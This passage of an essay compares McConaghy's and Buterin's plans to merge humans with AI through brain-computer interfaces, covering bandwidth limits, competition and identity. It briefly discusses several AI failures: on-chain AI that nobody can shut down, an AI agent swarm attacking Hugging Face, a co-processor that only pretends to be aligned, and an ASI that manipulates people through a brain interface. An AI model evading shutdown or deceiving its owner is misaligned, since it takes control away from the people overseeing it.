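Buterin's goal is nearly the same as McConaghy's. He, too, thinks someone will eventually build superintelligence unless a world government watches every small group with a few graphics chips. In 2023 he suggested merging with AI as a "happy path", and in 2025 he described it in three steps, which he says are far from original to him.

1. Developers build AI as tools for people to use, and avoid highly autonomous agents.
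2. They tighten the feedback between people and AI with virtual reality, sensors that pick up the electrical activity of muscles, and BCIs.
3. Over time, superintelligence becomes "a tightly coupled combination of machines and us".

An early example of the tools Buterin has in mind is an image editor in which a person and an AI take turns improving a picture. BCIs would later shorten each exchange from seconds to milliseconds, and uploading might follow. It is an open question for both Buterin and McConaghy whether this kind of merge can keep humans competitive. Both call the goal "human superintelligence". Buterin advises e/acc followers who want humanity to become superintelligent to work on BCIs, which is roughly what McConaghy proposes.

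Buterin and McConaghy differ on what AI developers should do in the meantime. Buterin wants them to build "mecha suits for the human mind" and not self-sustaining intelligent life. McConaghy asks nothing of them, takes their progress as given and tries to outpace it. So far developers have ignored Buterin's advice, as the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face shows. The longer they ignore it, the more his situation resembles McConaghy's.

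Buterin is also willing to slow AI down in an emergency. Critics of his 2023 essay objected that his defences might take decades to build, while superintelligence might be only years away. He found this their most convincing argument and responded with later proposals for legal liability and a soft pause. McConaghy also expects superintelligence within years, but he concludes that people should develop BCIs faster.

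McConaghy and Buterin may disagree most sharply about off switches, though neither addresses the other on this. Buterin's soft pause requires machines that people can stop, while McConaghy looks forward in his slides to AI agents and human minds that run on blockchains, where nobody can shut them down: "For sovereignty, it will all be on-chain". A person who has become software would have good reason to want that protection, but a hostile AI would have it too. McConaghy himself gives decentralization as the reason nobody could unplug a superintelligence.

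McConaghy and Buterin also differ on who should build BCIs. McConaghy hopes for dozens of competing start-ups. Buterin would prefer a security-minded open-source movement to take the lead, because closed companies would otherwise be reading from and writing to people's minds. He notes that the leading BCI projects are proprietary, and he wants better ways to fund open ones. He doesn't reject commercial money altogether. In the 80,000 Hours interview he speculates that a large BCI industry, backed by billions in venture capital, would have a reason to campaign against AI that is separate from humans. If McConaghy's start-ups grew into such an industry, they could do that lobbying.

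### Who should hold the power

Buterin's objection to concentrated power goes beyond governments. In 2023 he ran nine social media polls asking whether people would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years or monopolised by one group with a ten-year lead. The group was a company in some polls and a government or an international body in others. A majority chose the delay in every poll, and by at least two to one in seven of them. The samples were small, and Buterin's followers probably distrust authority more than most people do, but the results suggest that some opponents of central control would accept a slowdown if it applied to everyone.

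In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) raises the same objection to well-meaning AI companies. He is answering Scott Alexander, who wants to keep open a "plan C" in which companies that care about safety race ahead, pause among themselves when AI becomes truly dangerous, work on making it safe, and release it just before their rivals catch up. Buterin thinks this is equivalent to an openly nationalist race, since in both cases people speed up because they believe they are the good ones. According to EconoTimes' summary of the essay, *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he would combine publicly available models with distributed defences, cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight.

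McConaghy would probably agree about the danger of a single winner. He applies that worry to the privacy of thoughts, which he considers the biggest obstacle to the mass adoption of implants. Brain signals pass through layers of hardware and software, and a government, a company or a criminal could listen in at any layer. The freedom at stake is usually called cognitive liberty.

McConaghy takes his remedy from cryptocurrency. A Bitcoin key is a long secret number that lets whoever has it spend the coins, so Bitcoin users say that people who don't hold their own keys don't really own their coins. McConaghy's version is "Not your keys, not your thoughts". Brain data would stay encrypted with a key held by the user, and decentralized networks would store and process it so that no one company controlled the storage or computing.

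This would protect stored recordings fairly well. Live signals are harder to protect, because some program has to turn them into words or commands, and whoever controls that program could read them. Fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, might eventually help, but it is still much slower than ordinary computing. A key also can't stop an employer from requiring access as a condition of the job, or control what a device writes to the brain. And stolen thoughts can't be returned the way stolen coins can. McConaghy admits that he has only part of a solution, but it is the part of his programme that looks most like d/acc, because it is a defensive technology that spreads power.

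### The four positions compared

Entries marked "inferred" go beyond what the advocates state directly.

| Position | Speed | Human continuity | Who holds power | First action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bci/acc | Speed up BCIs; nobody can slow AI | Some future minds should descend from human ones | Many sovereign humans and AIs | Sell BCIs that ordinary people want |
| e/acc | Speed up technology in general | No special claim for humans or biology | Competing firms, states and other groups | Remove limits on experiment and competition (inferred) |
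| d/acc | Speed up defence; slow AI in an emergency | People keep their agency, eventually by merging with machines | Spread widely, with no trusted elite | Build defences and AI tools that people control |
| AI pause | Halt or slow the most capable AI | Humans stay in charge for now; supporters differ on what follows (inferred) | Governments or international bodies enforce the limit | Agree on limits and ways to verify them |

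## Whether merging with machines could keep humans competitive

Buterin and McConaghy both want people to become part of a superintelligence instead of its pets. Buterin thinks people should probably explore about ten ways to do this. McConaghy has settled on one and describes it in enough detail for others to check.

### A second brain that starts out weak

On The Jim Rutt Show, McConaghy proposes starting with a silicon co-processor about a tenth as powerful as the brain, because a much stronger machine on a narrow connection would feel to its owner like a separate being and might behave like one. The brain would continuously correct the machine. He compares this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which AI companies train a model on people's ratings of its answers, but here one person would give all the feedback in real time. As bandwidth increased, the machine's power would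 rise to half the brain's, then match it, and eventually reach 1,000 times as much.

McConaghy expects people to come to feel that the machine is part of them, as cyclists do with a bicycle. By the time someone is ninety and dying, he expects most of their thinking to happen in silicon, so losing the biological brain would be a minor loss.

Feedback works only while the person can tell good behaviour from bad. A machine much smarter than its owner might learn to please them instead of doing what they would want if they understood the situation. McConaghy seems to accept such a limit. He thinks direct correction works until the machine matches the brain, or perhaps has two to five times its power. After that, an intelligence may emerge in the silicon that feels like the owner, or more like a child who takes guidance but has a will of its own. He relies on the hope that its long history with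 the brain will keep it aligned as the machine grows from five to 1,000 times the brain's power.

If a brain equals 20 petaflops, as in McConaghy's unit, and a person supplies 10 bits of correction a second, a machine as powerful as a brain performs two million billion operations for every bit. At 1,000 times that power, the person would have to supply 10,000 bits a second to keep the same ratio. One correction can teach a general lesson, so the feedback per operation could safely fall somewhat. But McConaghy's rule is that power should rise only as bandwidth does, so he needs a great deal of bandwidth.

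### Implants first or customers first

A high-bandwidth device needs engineers to make it work, regulators to allow it in people's heads, and the public to want it. Neuralink is working on these in that order, beginning with patients. The other route begins with public demand for headsets and glasses, which need no surgery and give regulators little reason to object. In his slides, McConaghy expects people who buy these devices to move on to implants, partly because they will compare themselves with patients who already have them.

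McConaghy's main example is silent messaging, or "sming". The sender composes a message with eye-tracking, a brain-reading headset or throat sensors that pick up words too faint to hear. The recipient reads it as subtitles on a pair of glasses. People could also use the same equipment to ask a chatbot questions.

Eye-tracking and throat sensors don't read the brain, though. If they work well enough, millions of people could message silently without creating any demand for BCIs. McConaghy cites Stephen Hawking as proof that people can type with brain signals, but Hawking used a sensor that detected movements of his cheek. Rutt doubted that anyone would wear a device on their face to send slow texts, and thought such a device would have to be about five times better than a phone. McConaghy agreed with that standard, and trusts that some of the many start-ups he hopes for will meet it.

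### Ten bits a second

McConaghy assumes the brain has far more to send than speech or typing can carry. Zheng and Meister argue in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that it doesn't. They count only the choices that affect the outcome of a task. An expert typist types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

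Slow fingers don't seem to explain this. In blindfolded speedcubing, contestants study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. Since a cube has roughly 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, that works out to 12 bits a second for perception with very little movement. Elon Musk founded Neuralink partly to get past the slowness of fingers, but Zheng and Meister predict that he would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits a second, which a telephone can already carry.

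*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that other researchers contest the figure of ten bits a second. One estimate for speech is 39 bits a second, and reading runs at 28 to 45. But even 40 bits a second is only four times the contested figure, while McConaghy forecasts "100x+ bandwidth" in his slides.

Brain implants do not yet match ordinary speech. The best evidence comes from Nicholas Card and colleagues, who followed a man with ALS, a paralysing disease, as he used an implant at home almost daily for nearly two years. Nature Asia reports that he communicated almost two million words with it. The table converts his speed into bits using Zheng and Meister's method and compares it with two implants from 2023. The implants' speeds and error rates come from *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) and *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech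 Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026).

| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second | Words wrong in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable narration | 160 | 13 | – |
| Expert typing | 120 | 10 | – |
| Electrodes on the brain's surface, 2023 | 78 | 6.5 | 25.5% |
| Electrodes in the cortex, 2023 | 62 | 5.2 | 23.8% |
| Electrodes in the cortex, home use, 2026 | 56 | 4.7 | 0.8% |

Each implant result comes from a single person, so small differences in speed mean little. But accuracy has improved greatly since 2023, while speed has not. The implants are very valuable to someone who cannot speak, but a healthy person who had the brain surgery would communicate more slowly with the implant than they did before.

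More electrodes will help, but decoding improves only with the logarithm of their number. Going from 1,000 electrodes to 2,000 helps about as much as going from 100 to 200. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, adds that recording more of the brain doesn't necessarily help a person express more. As the electronics improve, the limit becomes how fast people can form an intention and confirm that they mean it.

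### Fast thoughts and pictures

McConaghy replies that he thinks much faster than he talks. Zheng and Meister call this impression "the Musk illusion". They argue that because a person could have any of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, they feel able to have them all at once. Zheng and Meister may be right, but every measurement they use comes from people acting through their bodies. Jiang, who is also sceptical of very large gains, says that the speed of any hidden inner stream is still an empirical question.

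McConaghy also thinks people could converse in pictures. A sensor would pick up a rough image from the visual cortex, an AI would turn it into a finished one, and the user would refine it over half a second to three seconds before sending it. The finished picture might contain millions of bits, but the AI supplies most of them. If the user has picked one image out of a million, they have contributed about 20 bits. That is 40 bits a second if it takes half a second and about 7 if it takes three, which is still in the range of speech and reading. Another limit is that the near-infrared sensors he favours for this measure blood flow, which takes several seconds to respond to brain activity.

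McConaghy hopes that people will eventually learn new visual languages, as telegraph operators learned to hear Morse code almost as speech. Research on spoken languages is discouraging, though. One team measured 17 languages and found that they all conveyed about 39 bits a second, because those spoken faster carried less information per syllable.

A wide connection might still help with control, even if thoughts are slow. Jiang notes that a BCI could pick up signals people don't choose to send, such as attention, fatigue or the brain's reaction to an error. A co-processor could learn from these all day, which would give it much more feedback than spoken instructions. But it would also learn from impulses that people reject, such as flashes of anger, and become aligned with those too. The owner could prevent this by confirming which signals count, but that would be slow.

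### The interface as a way in

Rutt objected that a hostile ASI might use a BCI to manipulate people. Hackers usually succeed by fooling someone, and an ASI that could stimulate neurons would have a much more powerful tool than words. McConaghy answered that the co-processor would exchange far more information with its owner's brain than with the outside world. He said the idea of being hacked by it would make no sense if it really was part of the owner, but he conceded that it might only be pretending to be.

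High bandwidth to the brain offers little protection, since a short malicious message can take over a large computer. The co-processor also can't stay offline, because its owner needs it to deal with the world. The danger depends on the device. If the device only reads the brain and shows replies on glasses, a hostile ASI can send nothing worse than the words and pictures it could already send to a phone, though it would learn much more about how the person reacts. But McConaghy's plan eventually calls for devices that also write to the brain.

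### Rivals with no brain attached

Rutt's other objection was that ASIs with no human attached would pull ahead. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how much the brain would slow a combined mind. Suppose the brain does a share f of a job at its usual speed and silicon does the rest 1,000 times faster. The combined mind then works 1/(f + (1 − f)/1000) times as fast as the brain alone.

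| Share of the job left to the brain | Speed of brain and silicon together | Lead of an ASI that does it all |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times | 101 times |
| 1% | 91 times | 11 times |
| 0.1% | 500 times | 2 times |

To stay within a factor of two of the independent ASI, a person can do only a thousandth of the work. They could still set the goals, as the head of a large company does with a few decisions a day, but they could do that by typing, without a brain-computer interface.

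McConaghy accepts that humans who merge with machines might still lose to AI, and calls it an open question. He hopes that people with co-processors will have more money and computing power than newly created AGIs, because humans will control nearly all resources at the start. This is hard to reconcile with his view that nobody can slow AI down. If people can keep chips and money away from independent AIs for long enough to matter, they can slow AI down, but if competition forces them to hand over those resources to whichever system earns the most, their advantage won't last.

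Rutt himself gave an encouraging example from chess. After Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, he said, teams of humans and computers could still beat unaided computers for about 18 years. McConaghy had seen the same thing in chip design. His first company's software invented analog circuits, but experienced designers rejected many of them because they could see problems that the simulator missed. The company did better once it gave the designers more control.

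The advantage in chess ended because the programs improved until a person who overruled the computer was more likely to spoil a good move than to correct a bad one. Rutt suggested that with faster progress in AI, a similar advantage might last 1.8 years. The success of the players and chip designers shows that human judgement can be worth adding to a machine for a while, but they used screens and keyboards, so it gives no reason to add that judgement through an implant.

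In the 80,000 Hours interview with Buterin, Rob Wiblin made the case against merging. He expected dangerous AGI to arrive before brain-computer interfaces were ready, and he doubted that a human-AI hybrid would be useful even if the interfaces came in time. He compared it to building a plane around a living bird, which nobody would do to fly from New York to London as fast as possible. He also argued that the competition that makes people adopt AI would push them to remove the human from the hybrid, unless someone could ban AI that worked alone.

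Buterin replied that flight is easy to specify, whereas success in the world often depends on politics and deception, which humans evolved for. He added that AI developers already build the plane around the bird, since they train their models on what humans have written and filmed. This is a good argument for the value of human knowledge but a weaker one for keeping a human attached, because a model trained on people's writing can run without those people. Buterin acknowledged that competition might eventually select against consciousness itself.

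Wiblin also wondered whether losing control would be so bad. He had enjoyed being a child while adults he didn't understand took care of things. Buterin answered that many people, such as multimillionaires who keep working, clearly prefer a harder life in which they matter. Wiblin thought that such people get more than their share of attention and that many others are content with a quiet family life. He granted that an ambitious minority might be enough to drive a merge.

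### Whether the silicon would be the same person

McConaghy writes "Remember, it's all still you!" on his slide about the stage when the silicon is far more powerful than the brain. He offers little argument for this beyond the feeling of ownership that people have for bicycles and keyboards. That feeling doesn't show that a person could live on as the silicon after the brain dies, since cyclists don't think they could live on as their bicycles. He also predicts that the silicon will insist it is the person whether or not that is true, so its testimony wouldn't help settle the question.

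Some philosophers, following Derek Parfit, think that what matters in survival is the continuity of memory and character, regardless of what carries them. On that view, McConaghy could be right if enough of the person has moved to the co-processor. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who absorbed information at a memory champion's pace for a hundred years would take in less than four gigabytes. This supports his case, because there may be surprisingly little to copy. But the co-processor grows beside the brain rather than replacing it piece by piece, so a memory that the owner never recalled while connected might never reach the co-processor.

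If the silicon can run alone, someone could switch on an independent copy the day before the owner dies. The owner would then be looking at another being with their memories, and might reasonably feel that they were still about to die. Parfit's followers would say the owner should care less about this than they do. People who think a person is a living animal, or who doubt that silicon can be conscious, would say the owner really does die.

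The survival of individuals matters less to McConaghy's programme than to its customers, since even a copy would have a human history.

### Who has to merge

The host's description of McConaghy's August 2025 interview on Audio Tokens uses the slogan "If you can't beat 'em, join 'em" and shows no change from his earlier position. McConaghy himself says that a good part of humanity must merge with machines, meaning billions of users, or at least millions.

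These targets are very different. A million people would be about one in 8,000 of the world's population. Everyone else would depend on them for protection, and McConaghy's own ant analogy implies that a neighbour with a co-processor might ignore the rights of those without one. People who chose to stay biological would also earn less if employers preferred enhanced workers.

### The race since February 2024

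Vance recounts in *The Merge* that Neuralink put its first implant in a person, Noland Arbaugh, on 28 January 2024. By November 2026 the company had more than 30 participants and permission from the US Food and Drug Administration to begin what it calls the first American pivotal trial of an implantable BCI. A pivotal trial is a large trial that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman points out that the implant is still experimental in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. The trial is for people with paralysis, and those with ALS may be eligible.

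Neuralink went from one person to 30 in 34 months, doubling about every seven months. At that pace it would reach a million people in about 2035 and a billion in about 2041, whereas McConaghy expected ASI by 2034 at the latest. Growth from a single patient is a poor guide to later growth, and regulatory approval could speed it up. But these devices would let people control a computer, and even millions of them would not be co-processors that compete with an ASI.

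OpenAI announced in *Investing in Merge Labs* (January 2026) that it had joined the first funding round of Merge Labs, a laboratory that wants to connect brains and AI at much higher bandwidth. Altman co-founded the laboratory in a personal capacity. OpenAI hopes for a "natural, human-centered way for anyone to seamlessly interact with AI". That could mean a better connection to a company's AI, whereas McConaghy wants people to have a machine that belongs to them alone. OpenAI also expects AI to speed up research on interfaces, so progress in AI may also advance the technology McConaghy hopes will let humans keep up with it.

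Other companies are trying to avoid brain surgery:

- Bridge Neurotech raised $13.5 million to read the brain with ultrasound, according to Constantin (2026), in *The pieces are finally in place*.
- Subsense wants people to inhale magnetically controlled particles that would read and stimulate neurons. The futurist Ray Kurzweil joined it as an adviser in September, but it is still experimenting on mice, as Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports.
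- Conduit is developing thought-to-text models that use signals from outside the skull. Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, predicts that within a couple of years people will talk to AI mainly by thinking.

Bashkansky, who works for Conduit, imagines a morning in 2027 when a headband turns her vague confusion about a chart into a clear request to relabel it. The model does this partly by guessing what she would probably say. In *From Neurons to Conversation*, Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026) warn that such guesses can outweigh the evidence from the brain. The result may seem like telepathy while the machine makes more of the decisions. They also report that decoders often need retraining as signals change, and that methods without implants generally have lower signal quality or speed.

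In his slides, McConaghy suggests writing to the brain with optogenetics, which alters neurons so that they respond to light. On 17 November Neuralink received a patent on a related idea, in which neurons grown outside the body sit on the brain's surface, grow into it and receive signals as light. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) names two inventors who founded another company in 2021, so the idea is probably at least five years old. The patent doesn't show that it works in people.

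McConaghy used GPT-4 as his example of current AI when he spoke to Rutt. Less than three years later, according to Amodei, AI was helping to build its own successors. Developers can copy a better model onto thousands of machines in a day, while each new Neuralink user still needs a surgeon to cut a hole in their skull.
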